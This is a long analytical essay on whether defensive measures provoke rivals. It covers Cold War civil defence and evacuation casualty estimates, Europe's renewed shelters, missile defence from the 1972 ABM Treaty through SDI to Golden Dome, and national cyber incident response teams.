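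The published casualty estimates that differed most were those of the aircraft company Boeing and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Boeing's 1977 study supported the alarmed view of the Soviet programme and gave its results as shares of the Soviet population, then about 260 million. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, compared the two sets of estimates in *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

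| Estimate | Situation | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | People walk out of the cities for a day and dig no shelters | 27 per cent, or about 70 million |
| Boeing | The same, but they dig simple shelters | 4 per cent, or about 10 million |
| Boeing | Full evacuation, no protection from fallout | 8 per cent, or about 21 million |
| Boeing | Full evacuation with hasty shelters | 2 per cent, or about 5 million |
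| ACDA | Evacuation, with the United States not aiming at the evacuees | 25–35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation, with the United States aiming at them | About 50 million |
| ACDA | The same, using reserve weapons exploded at ground level to increase fallout | 70–85 million |

The lowest and highest figures both assume that the evacuation succeeds, yet they differ by a factor of about fifteen. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about how well evacuees could dig shelters. Tests by Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that American families with tools and instructions could build an adequate fallout shelter in 24 to 36 hours, but frozen or muddy ground would slow them. ACDA assumed that between a third and two-thirds of the evacuees would have little protection. The rest of the difference depends largely on whether an American president would deliberately target evacuees in the countryside,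 which engineering tests could not settle.

ACDA was equally doubtful about shelters in the cities. It calculated that they might reduce deaths by 20 per cent, and that extra American weapons could cancel even that reduction. *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that destroying a well-built shelter requires exploding the bomb closer to the ground, which reduces the area over which it flattens ordinary buildings. But a country with thousands of warheads can accept some loss of efficiency.

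The estimates partly support both camps. Wigner was right that evacuation could save tens of millions of people, since even ACDA expected far fewer deaths than in an unprepared country if evacuees were not targeted. The sceptics had the better argument about deterrence. A Soviet leader who relied on Boeing's 2 per cent estimate to order an attack would be staking the country on good weather, working transport and American restraint, and would lose most of its industry even with all three.

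### Emptying the cities

A shelter under a factory can stand ready for years without anyone noticing a change. An evacuation, however, helps only if people leave before the attack, so a government has to order it while peace is still possible. If war does not come, the country has stopped much of its economy and put millions of people on the roads for nothing. The order may also provoke the attack it was meant to guard against, as Waskow had warned of American evacuation plans.

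If Soviet leaders expected an attack and told their people to evacuate, American officials would hear the broadcasts at once. They could not tell whether the Soviets feared an attack or were planning one, but either possibility would be a reason to put more bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea. The CIA acknowledged that a real opponent might well raise its readiness, although the agency's own calculation had assumed that it would not.

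Soviet leaders would then see American forces preparing for war when the Soviet population was most exposed. A 1978 National Security Council study estimated that an American attack halfway through the evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one after it had finished. Moscow would therefore have good reason to fear those few days, and a general who thought war certain might want to strike first. In Washington, someone could argue that the president should act before the evacuation finished, because the American threat was weakening as trains carried people out of the cities.

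In 1975 Schlesinger ordered work on "crisis relocation", the American term for evacuation. According to a federal history of civil defence posted online by ORAU, a consortium of American universities, he wanted the United States to be able to save lives if an attack seemed near, and to respond in kind if the Soviet Union tried to intimidate it by evacuating Soviet cities. Each government could thus treat the other's evacuation as a reason to begin its own, and neither could be sure whether the other was evacuating to put pressure on it or to protect people from an expected attack.

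Ending an evacuation would also be difficult. According to the National Security Council study, it was doubtful that either country could keep its people away for more than about a month, because workers would have to travel back to their factories and morale would suffer. A leader who had evacuated the cities would therefore face a deadline for reaching a settlement. Bringing people home without one would expose them again, while leaving them in temporary housing would slowly weaken the economy.

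A government planning a surprise attack would be foolish to announce an evacuation several days beforehand, because the United States would go on alert and put more of its bombers and submarines out of reach of a first strike. ACDA counted those alerted weapons among the means of defeating Soviet shelters. An evacuation is therefore better evidence of fear than of a plan to attack. But frightened governments can also start wars, and officials with a few days to decide might not find this reasoning reassuring enough to keep their bombers on the ground. Neither superpower ever ordered a general evacuation, so nobody knows how the other would have responded.

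In 1966 a group that included the civil defence supporters Kahn, Wigner and Lewis Strauss wrote to President Johnson, warning that even simple protective measures might seem too provocative to order in a fast-moving crisis. They wanted permanent shelters for that reason. However, the National Security Council study found that an attacker could overcome fixed shelters more easily than a dispersed population, by using more or different weapons. Dispersing the population would save the most lives, but it was also the measure most likely to alarm a rival in a crisis.

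### Washington's answer

Carter ordered a full review in *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC–32* (Office of the Historian). Samuel Huntington, a political scientist then on the National Security Council staff, led the review, which set out three views of how civil defence affects stability. Some analysts thought the imbalance would encourage Soviet risk-taking and sap American confidence in a crisis. Others believed that leaders gave civil defence no thought when making decisions, and claimed that it had never influenced an American decision in past crises. A third group feared, as Waskow had, that civil defence would give policymakers an illusion of safety, and thought that exaggerated claims about shelters could do more harm than the shelters themselves.

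In *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, a memorandum from the summer of 1978, Huntington pressed for "equivalent survivability", under which roughly the same proportion of each country's leaders, people and economy would survive a nuclear war. His main evidence was a study's estimate that by the mid-1980s about 50 per cent of Americans would initially survive, against 85 per cent of Soviet citizens. These figures were the midpoints of wide ranges, and they compared Americans who had mostly stayed at home with Soviet citizens who had left the cities. The midpoints were 50 and 70 per cent if both populations stayed at home, and 75 and 85 per cent if both evacuated. The study attributed the remaining differences mainly to the larger explosive power that Soviet forces were expected to deliver.

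Huntington's preferred programme would cost $1,625 million over five years, compared with $700 million for continuing as before. It would prepare host areas to house, feed and shelter evacuees, and would cut the time needed to put the plans into effect from a year to one or two weeks. He expected about 55 million additional survivors, at an extra cost of roughly $17 each. The estimate depended on a successful evacuation with about a week's warning, and part of its range came from bargaining between agencies, as ACDA had insisted that the bottom end be low.

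Carter's directive PD-41, signed in September 1978, adopted much of this thinking. It made civil defence part of the strategic balance, to strengthen deterrence and make it harder for Moscow to coerce the United States in a crisis. This was a change of doctrine, since Kennedy had presented shelters as insurance. But the next appropriation was the lowest ever after inflation, by ORAU's account. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), told the president in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* that the directive had restored defence to the strategic balance, "even if only a small part".

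President Reagan asked for more in 1982, with a plan to spend $4.2 billion over seven years on evacuation plans and shelters and to prepare for a decision on protecting key industries and their workers. A February directive, reproduced in FAS's *NSDD 23*, set a goal that at least 80 per cent of the population should survive an attack that came with enough warning. In the March version, held by the Reagan Library, the goal is only "a substantial portion". Under both versions, civil defence was meant to help maintain the perception that the strategic balance favoured the United States.

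That aim fits badly with the claim that equal programmes would calm the rivalry, because the two sides cannot both be ahead. The Heritage Foundation made this claim, arguing that unequal protection might persuade the Kremlin that it could attack and survive retaliation, whereas parallel programmes would make war less likely. But American shelters would not increase Soviet deaths in a retaliatory strike. They could deter Moscow only by making an American president more willing to retaliate, or by denying Moscow whatever it hoped to gain from killing Americans. Equal programmes would therefore address Nitze's fear of a paralysed president, but not Jervis's fear that two well-protected governments would each have less reason to hold back.

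Kahn was still defending civil defence two decades after his first book on the subject. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, Kahn (1984) argued that reducing the deaths in a nuclear war from 50–100 million to 10–40 million would be worth the effort and would not make war appreciably more likely. He also doubted that arms races were driven by each side reacting to the other, because a government had to commit itself to a weapon ten to fifteen years before it entered service in any quantity. If he was right, neither Soviet nor American shelters would have had much effect on the other side's missile plans.

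The budgets of the 1970s support him on this narrow point. Rumsfeld asked for $124 million for civil defence in the same season that he warned of the asymmetry, and the White House budget office cut the request to $76 million. Brzezinski described a broad change in American nuclear strategy, but he attributed it to the growth of Soviet forces as a whole, with civil defence as one item among several. American officials worried about the shelters for years without spending much in response. Advocates of better American missiles could cite Soviet shelters, but Soviet missiles and bombers were a much stronger reason.

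Congress funded only part of Reagan's proposal. Opponents argued both that civil defence was useless and that the proposal would make nuclear war plans believable to Moscow and acceptable to Americans. The House Appropriations Committee favoured more civil defence but did not believe that crisis relocation would work. For 1983 Congress voted $147.8 million of the $252 million Reagan had requested, and by 1985 it was providing $190 million against a planned $355 million. More than half of the programme's $4.2 billion was due in its last two years, so most of it never came close to starting.

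Local governments had to prepare the evacuation plans, and some refused. The councils of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Boulder, Colorado, were among the best known to do so, objecting that the plans would mislead people about surviving a nuclear war. The Federal Emergency Management Agency responded by combining attack planning with preparation for floods, hurricanes and industrial accidents. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 259* (1987) supported this "all-hazard" approach as long as it also helped to prepare for an attack. When the Cold War ended, the separate civil defence bodies merged into ordinary emergency management, as CNA (2026) recounts.

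### Europe builds again

European governments returned to civil defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland had never given it up. Its law has long required shelters in larger new buildings, a cheap but slow method that American analysts recommended in the 1970s, estimating that it might take twenty years to protect a city. Finland's interior ministry counts about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million people in a country of 5.6 million. Sweden has some 64,000 shelters with about 7 million places, and in November 2024 it began posting every household a booklet on what to do in a crisis or war.

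Countries that had let their shelters decay are starting from much less. A Polish law in force since January 2025 commits at least 0.3 per cent of national output each year to civil protection. In June 2025 Germany had fewer than 600 public shelters left, with room for about half a million of its 83 million people. That month the head of its civil protection office proposed finding a million places in tunnels, underground stations and car parks. Under the European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy, published in March 2025, households should be able to look after themselves for 72 hours. Russia is also building shelters, and in November 2024 an institute under its emergencies ministry announced production of a mobile one that holds 54 people and can protect them for two days.

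Moscow's best-known complaint of this period was about weapons. When EU leaders agreed to raise defence spending in March 2025, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that this militarisation was aimed mainly at Russia. Europe's basement shelters and water supplies drew far less attention in Moscow than Soviet shelters had drawn in Washington. Public statements are weak evidence of what Russian planners think, but there are good reasons why they might worry less about civil defence than Nitze did.

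None of these four countries has nuclear weapons of its own, so sheltering its people does not prepare it to launch a nuclear first strike and survive the retaliation. The programmes also do not depend on evacuating cities at the height of a crisis. Most of the new effort is meant to protect people from drones and conventional missiles, as used against Ukraine, and a strong basement helps a great deal against these. A Finnish shelter can save people from such attacks without changing what Russia's nuclear forces could do to Helsinki.

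NATO membership complicates this. All four countries are now allies of the United States, so a Russian planner could consider their shelters together with American missiles, much as Nitze considered Soviet shelters together with Soviet missiles. Well-protected allies might also stand firmer against Russian nuclear threats. For Europeans that is a large part of the purpose, but it would reduce Moscow's leverage. The effect should remain small while the shelters offer little protection against a direct nuclear attack on a city, and while the American population, whose exposure matters most to an American president, has almost no protection.

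## Missile defence from the 1972 treaty to Golden Dome

Governments have mostly tolerated their rivals' shelters but have objected far more to missile defence, which uses interceptors to destroy warheads before they reach their targets. They have objected even though no country has ever had a system that could stop more than a small part of a large attack.

### A shield that stops 50 warheads

Suppose country A has enough interceptors to stop 50 warheads, and country B has 200 warheads. If B strikes first with all of them, 150 land and A is in ruins. If A strikes first and destroys 80 per cent of B's force, B has 40 warheads left to fire back, and A's interceptors stop them all. Without the interceptors, those 40 would have landed, and that prospect would probably have kept A from attacking.

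The shield is therefore of little use to A if B attacks first, but very useful if A does. In a crisis, B also has more reason to fire early, since any warheads it holds back may never get through. This worsens the reciprocal fear of attack that Schelling described.

B now needs 90 warheads to survive A's first strike if it is to land 40, because the shield will stop 50. If only a fifth of its force survives, B must start with 450 warheads. It could instead keep its 200 and base them so that 45 per cent survive, for example by moving some to submarines. In general, B needs (*R* + *I*)/*s* warheads, where *R* is the number it wants to land, *I* is the number the shield stops and *s* is the share of its force that survives. For each further warhead that A can stop, B must add 1/*s* warheads, which is five when a fifth of the force survives and just over two when 45 per cent does.

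Either remedy restores B's deterrent. Expanding to 450 warheads would also let B land 400 in a first strike instead of 150, giving A good reason to build more missiles and interceptors, but hiding the original 200 would not increase what B could do by striking first. A cheaper option is for B to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack. That would save most of the force, but B's leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

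Real planners do not know these numbers. A's planners have to protect their own cities, so they will tend to assume that many interceptors miss, while B's planners have to assume that the interceptors hit. Both governments can therefore feel less safe than they would if they knew how well the shield worked.

### What the Pentagon calculated

American officials adopted this reasoning largely because of cost. In January 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, completed a study for Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's head of research. The calculations in the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964) used costs of $400 million for the radar installation at each defended area and $1.25 million for each interceptor.

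Without missile defence, 210 reliable Soviet missiles aimed at cities would destroy half of American industry. With $9.3 billion of missile and bomber defences around 15 areas, the Soviet Union would need 300 missiles to do the same damage. Another $8.1 billion would raise the number to 410, and a further $12.7 billion to 530. The United States would thus pay roughly $75–105 million for each extra missile the Soviet Union had to buy. Fallout shelters would be a better first purchase for saving lives. Against 400 missiles, $5.8 billion of shelters would raise the surviving share of the population from 30 to 52 per cent, while a further $30 billion of active defence would raise it only to 66 per cent.

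Defence was difficult partly because the defender had to choose in advance which cities to protect, and the attacker could then strike the others first. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), the study's main conclusion was that a larger attack could overwhelm any such defence for less money than the defence cost. Kent credits this finding with moving American policy away from damage limitation and towards a secure ability to retaliate.

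The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, a system of fast interceptors and electronically steered radars. Late in 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised against using it to defend cities from a heavy Soviet attack. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared a light system, with extra protection for 25 cities, to a heavier one for 50. He estimated their costs at $9.9 billion and $19.4 billion, but warned that the final bill might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. His estimates of American deaths in a hypothetical war in 1976 depended mainly on whether the Soviet Union responded to the deployment.

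| American programme | American deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first | American deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No missile defence | 100 million | 80 million |
| Light defence, no Soviet response | 15 million | 15 million |
| Heavy defence, no Soviet response | 10 million | 5 million |
| Light defence, Soviet Union adds 200 mobile missiles | 90 million | 75 million |
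| Heavy defence, Soviet Union adds 650 mobile missiles | 75 million | 70 million |

Soviet planners had to be able to retaliate after an American attack, so McNamara expected them to judge their needs by the number of deaths they could cause in retaliation. A light defence would cut that number from 80 million to 15 million. He thought it virtually certain that the Soviets would act to restore their deterrent.

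The cost of offsetting the American shield depended on how many American deaths Moscow considered enough to deter an attack. If 22 million were enough, the Soviet Union could offset four dollars of American defence with one dollar of its own. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million Moscow would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. The Soviet responses in McNamara's table bring American deaths back to at least 70 million, so they would apparently have cost Moscow more than the shield cost Washington. His forecast therefore depended less on the low cost of offence than on his belief that Soviet leaders would pay whatever their deterrent required. He also wrote that the shield would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", though he estimated that the heavy version would still save 25 million people from a Soviet first strike.

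McNamara was himself responding to Soviet defences. The Soviet Union was building interceptor sites around Moscow, where he expected 96 launchers by about 1970, and a second network that the Americans called Tallinn. Intelligence analysts disagreed about whether Tallinn could stop missiles or only aircraft. McNamara planned for missile defences around the major Soviet cities, but Tallinn turned out to be an anti-aircraft system. His response included a new submarine missile, Poseidon, and Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three separately aimed warheads. Putting several warheads on each missile is a cheap way to overwhelm a defence.

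The responsible minister told his president that he was buying weapons because of the defence, which is rare direct evidence that a defence changed a rival's plans. But he was responding largely to a shield that did not exist. His remedy was also dangerous, because multiple warheads strengthen a country's first strike and make each of its missiles a more valuable target. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying three destroys more warheads than it uses, which is impossible if every missile carries one.

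### From Glassboro to the treaty

McNamara wanted to prevent this competition by agreement. President Johnson took him to meet the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Johnson asked repeatedly when talks on missile defence could begin. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the main cause of tension, and that mankind would gain nothing from a ban on defences while the offensive build-up continued. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach. In London that February, he had asked British ministers what kind of philosophy was concerned with killing people as cheaply as possible.

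His objection has moral force, since an interceptor kills nobody and most people expect their government to protect them if it can. It would also be a good strategic argument in a world with few offensive missiles. But A's interceptors endanger B only because A also has the missiles to destroy most of B's force, and neither superpower was offering to give those missiles up. McNamara replied at Glassboro that he wanted to limit both offensive and defensive weapons.

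The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that Kosygin was baffled because the Soviet military kept nuclear doctrine to itself and the party's leaders had probably never heard the argument in detail. That August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American official that his government had been debating the problem at length, and hinted that the resistance came from the military.

McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that a nuclear build-up by either side, whether offensive or defensive, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the intention behind it (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He argued that a heavy American missile defence would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to build enough missiles to overcome it. He then announced that the United States would nevertheless deploy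 a light missile defence against China.

In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Halperin (2011) calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair. But the choice had some strategic logic. McNamara had estimated in an earlier memorandum that a limited system costing about $4 billion could hold American deaths below two million in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles, and could save 200–300 Minuteman missiles from a heavy Soviet attack. A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* thought the decision was more diplomatic than defensive, because it gave Washington something to bargain with.

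By May 1972 Soviet leaders had accepted that defences needed limits too. That month President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow, along with an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The treaty banned any defence of a whole country and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptor launchers each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per side. Some writers on AI now cite the treaty as a model for agreements about data centres.

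It is hard to tell how much the treaty restrained either side. According to American briefing notes from the month of the signing, the American system would have stayed limited in any case, and the United States shut its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. The limit on defence also did not stop offensive arsenals from growing. The interim agreement did not limit warheads, and by the mid-1980s each superpower had around 10,000 strategic warheads. The United States kept its multiple warheads even though the treaty had removed the main reason McNamara had given for them. The arsenals might have grown even larger if each side had also faced a national missile defence, but their growth under the treaty shows that missile defence cannot have been the only cause.

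### Wohlstetter's challenge

Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1958 that American forces were vulnerable to surprise attack, rejected the whole action-reaction theory in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, calling it a "portentous tautology". If any Soviet purchase that follows an American one counts as a reaction to it, no evidence could contradict the theory.

Wohlstetter also compared Pentagon forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built. If fear were driving an arms race, American officials should have overestimated future Soviet forces and spent more each year to match them. He found that in the 1960s they usually predicted too few Soviet missiles. Adjusted for inflation, American spending on strategic forces had fallen since about 1960, and so had the total explosive power of the arsenal.

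McNamara's memorandum contains an example of the forecasting error. In November 1965 intelligence officials expected the Soviet Union to have 300–360 of its two newest land-based missiles by mid-1968. Less than a year later they raised the estimate to 450–540. The United States had not yet decided to deploy any missile defence, so the faster build-up was not a response to one. The Soviet Union was more probably catching up with the much larger American missile force.

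American launcher numbers also support Wohlstetter. McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on submarines in his 1967 speech, and the memorandum projected the same totals for 1976. But those missiles, with 27 larger ones, would carry 6,931 warheads in 1976, an average of about four each. Preparation to overwhelm a defence would explain this much better than a theory in which each side matches the other's missiles.

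McNamara had not always based his requirements on what the Soviet Union was doing. In 1962 he told President Kennedy that he would take whatever number of strategic weapons a reasonable person thought necessary and buy twice as many. Harold Brown later observed that the Soviets built up whether or not the Americans did. Missile defence therefore explains the turn to multiple warheads better than it explains the size of either country's missile force. Wohlstetter accepted that the superpowers were competing but complained that the United States was not competing hard enough.

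### Reagan's shield and Nitze's tests

In a speech in March 1983, President Reagan proposed research on a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and much of its research concerned interceptors and beam weapons in space. Like Kosygin, Reagan thought it better to protect people than to threaten revenge. He also acknowledged that defences paired with offensive weapons could appear to support an aggressive policy. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied within days that the plan would disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat.

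Paul Nitze, who had been alarmed by Soviet shelters in 1976, was now Reagan's arms control adviser. In February 1985 he proposed that the United States deploy such a shield only if it was effective, survivable and cheaper at the margin than the offence. Survivable meant able to withstand an attack on the shield itself. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an enemy might begin a war by destroying them, and a government that depended on fragile satellites would be nervous in any crisis. Cheaper at the margin meant that the cost-exchange ratio favoured the defender, so a rival would have no incentive to build more missiles.

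A shield can pass Nitze's cost test partly because its owner has an excellent first-strike force, which is when a rival should fear the shield most. In the earlier example, B must buy five more warheads for each one that A can stop, because A can destroy four-fifths of B's force on the ground. If A could not attack that force, B would need only one. Nitze's answer was to combine defences with deep cuts in offensive weapons, over a long transition that the two sides would manage together.

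In October 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on drastic nuclear cuts at their summit in Reykjavik. Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov thought Moscow was wrong to make cuts depend on limits to a shield it could easily defeat. Gorbachev soon dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, which the two countries agreed to abolish in 1987.

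Some supporters of SDI say that it forced the Soviet Union into an arms race it could not afford. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, examined official Soviet documents for a 2017 article in *Science & Global Security* and found little support for this. Soviet leaders were seriously concerned, but they soon found ways to avoid matching the American programme, and focused on missiles that could get past a shield and weapons that could destroy satellites. He concluded that SDI had complicated arms control more than it had helped it. The United States never deployed the system, so no version of it had to pass Nitze's tests.

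### After the treaty

President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, arguing that the United States needed protection from states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and he had just signed an agreement to reduce deployed strategic warheads. The New START treaty of 2010 reduced them again, to 1,550 on each side. But the day after the American withdrawal, Moscow renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. This decision was clearly linked to missile defence, because the Russian parliament had made its approval of START II conditional on the ABM Treaty's survival.

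In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty and to the interceptors that followed. In War on the Rocks, the physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego describe these weapons and accept his explanation that they were a direct response to American policy. Sarmat is a heavy missile that can reach the United States from the south. Avangard is a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at great speed. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to destroy coastal cities, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with almost unlimited range.

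The designs fit that explanation, since all four avoid the paths that American interceptors cover. But the United States had only 44 interceptors able to engage long-range missiles, and Russia's existing force could easily overwhelm them. Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile that Russia had to retire anyway, and work on gliding warheads goes back to the Soviet response to SDI. Russian leaders may have wanted to guard against a much larger future American system, to gain prestige, or to justify weapons that Russian industry was eager to build. It is impossible to tell from Putin's speech which motive mattered most, because blaming Washington suited all of them.

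China had a stronger reason to worry. In 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. A first strike might have left a handful, which a few dozen interceptors could plausibly have stopped. China has since built mobile missiles, submarines and several hundred silos. By American estimates, its arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

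Interceptors alone seem a poor explanation for such a large increase in China's nuclear force so long after the United States deployed them. Accurate American missiles threatened that force even without a shield, and Chinese leaders may also want more freedom to act over Taiwan, or equal status with the United States and Russia. Both a shield and the threat of a first strike would justify building more warheads, so the number of Chinese missiles does not show which one China is responding to. China's work on a weapon that would enter low orbit and approach from an undefended direction is better evidence that missile defence matters to its planners.

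### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans to defend the United States against every kind of missile from any adversary, including Russia and China. According to the Atlantic Council, this reversed the US policy since 1999 of seeking a limited defence against smaller states and relying on deterrence against larger ones. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) reports that Trump said the system, now called Golden Dome, would permanently end the missile threat to the country.

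The programme's first stage, due by 2028, has narrower goals. General Michael Guetlein, who heads the programme, said in September 2026 that this stage would integrate existing systems to protect against attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system able to carry out Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office's analysts on the design.

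Interceptors in orbit are the most contentious part of Golden Dome. Congress provided $5.6 billion for them in 2025. Twelve contractors passed a first round of ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition, according to Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026).

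In May 2025 China's foreign ministry said Golden Dome had "clear offensive implications" and would risk an arms race in space, TRT World reported. At first Russia responded more mildly. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the plan a sovereign matter for the United States and noted that there were no details yet. By January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was calling it highly provocative, according to Fox News. New START's limits expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

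That May, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome an obvious threat to strategic stability, according to Reuters' *US 'Golden Dome' plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026). They objected in particular to plans for destroying missiles before launch. Such plans would pair the shield with a first strike, the combination that makes a shield most dangerous. In October, RIA Novosti (2026) reported a Russian foreign ministry official as saying that Washington would soon put weapons in orbit. Neither government is a neutral judge. The statement that blamed Washington for letting New START expire also expressed Russia's support for China's refusal to join talks on nuclear cuts.

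Supporters of Golden Dome mostly worry about attacks much smaller than an all-out war. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* warns of coercive or limited nuclear strikes, and the Atlantic Council cites American officials who said Russia had a strategy of using a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war on good terms. An American president facing such a strike might have to choose between giving way and risking national destruction. If a shield could stop a dozen missiles, Russia would have to fire many more to be sure of success, and a much larger attack would be more likely to bring the full retaliation Russia hoped to avoid. This form of deterrence, called deterrence by denial, does not require a shield that could stop every missile.

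Kahn had argued that shelters would make American promises to allies more believable. Missile defence could do the same for American promises to South Korea and Japan, now that North Korea may be able to destroy American cities. The cost-exchange ratio also matters less against North Korea, because the United States can afford to spend many times what such a poor country spends on missiles.

Supporters add that the threat has changed. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* argues that existing defences are suited to stopping a few ballistic missiles and would work poorly against the waves of drones, cruise missiles and manoeuvring weapons seen in recent wars. Like Europe's new shelters, defences against conventional attack have little effect on nuclear deterrence.

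The shield may also have value in negotiations. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, told Fox News that Golden Dome was an "incredible bargaining chip" even before anyone had built it. There is some precedent for this, since the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences only after the United States had begun to build its own. But a bargaining chip is useful only to a government willing to trade it. Reagan was not willing at Reykjavik, and Trump has promised a permanent end to the missile threat, which leaves him little room to trade the shield away.

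In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), Lamb and Grego doubt that even the limited version will work. They note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion (in 2025 dollars) on missile defence over about seventy years, but no system has shown that it can intercept a single long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. North Korea may soon be able to fire 20 long-range missiles, each with several warheads, along with decoys. A limited Russian or Chinese strike could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. Lamb and Grego expect that, for the next fifteen years, the current ground-based system will handle only a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Brookings's *An Iron Dome for America* is more positive about the technology but agrees that Russia or China could overwhelm a large shield with decoys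 or more missiles.

Interceptors in orbit are supposed to avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines still burn, before it releases its warheads. According to Lamb and Grego, such a system could not confidently fire until about 75 seconds after launch. It would then have 45 to 75 seconds to reach most current missiles, and only about 25 seconds for some fired from submarines. Any time a person spent checking the warning would reduce the time left to intercept, so a crisis could depend on an automatic decision. The same interceptors could destroy satellites, and rivals might attack them while the United States was still putting them into orbit.

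Lamb and Grego also argue that a shield can be dangerous even if it is ineffective, because rivals plan for what it might become. McNamara's reaction to Tallinn supports them. But the danger depends heavily on the shield's size and purpose. If a first strike destroyed 80 per cent of a Russian force of 1,550 warheads, 310 would remain, and a shield that stopped 60 of them would let 250 through, leaving Moscow with its deterrent. The same shield could stop all the surviving warheads of a much smaller Chinese force. Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack is less threatening still, since it mainly ensures that somebody can order retaliation.

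Russia could therefore tolerate a limited shield fairly easily if it were confident that the shield would stay limited. The ABM Treaty provided that confidence by capping the number of launchers and banning space-based interceptors. Trump's order gives Russia reason to doubt that the shield will stay limited, and the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret. Now that New START has expired, Russia can respond quickly by putting more warheads on the missiles it already has, the remedy McNamara chose in 1966.

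## Cyber incident response teams

A team that repairs hacked computers is much closer to purely defensive than a missile interceptor, which can protect a city but can also support a first strike. In 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, and nobody had the job of coordinating a response. The Pentagon's research agency then paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team, or CERT. Well over a hundred countries now have a national CERT.

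### From detection to restoration

Suppose hackers get into a hospital's network. The response team may first learn of it when monitoring software detects a computer contacting a suspicious address, or when a nurse cannot open a file. The team searches the network's logs to find out how the hackers got in, which machines they control and what they have taken.

The team then contains the intrusion by disconnecting infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and blocking the addresses from which the intruders send commands. If it acts before it has found every infected machine, it alerts the intruders, who can hide or start destroying data, but waiting gives them longer to steal. Responders then remove the malicious code, close the flaw that let it in, and rebuild the hospital's systems from backups made before the intrusion. A national team also passes the technical traces to other hospitals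 so they can look for the same intruders.

Little of what incident response teams do would help anyone attack a foreign power grid. An attacker needs a way into the grid's computers and detailed knowledge of how they work, whereas responders work on networks whose owners have invited them in. The skills do overlap, since an analyst who takes malicious code apart learns how to write it.

Response teams can also hold information useful for attack, because researchers often tell them about software flaws before a fix exists. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that these reports also reached the national response team and bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

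### A rule to protect the responders

In 2015 government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary rules for states' behaviour online. Under these rules, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad (United Nations, 2015). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* lists the protection of response teams among the rules that the United States had wanted. The experts also urged every state to set up or designate a national team, and suggested treating it as critical infrastructure, according to an extract in the Cyber Policy Portal.

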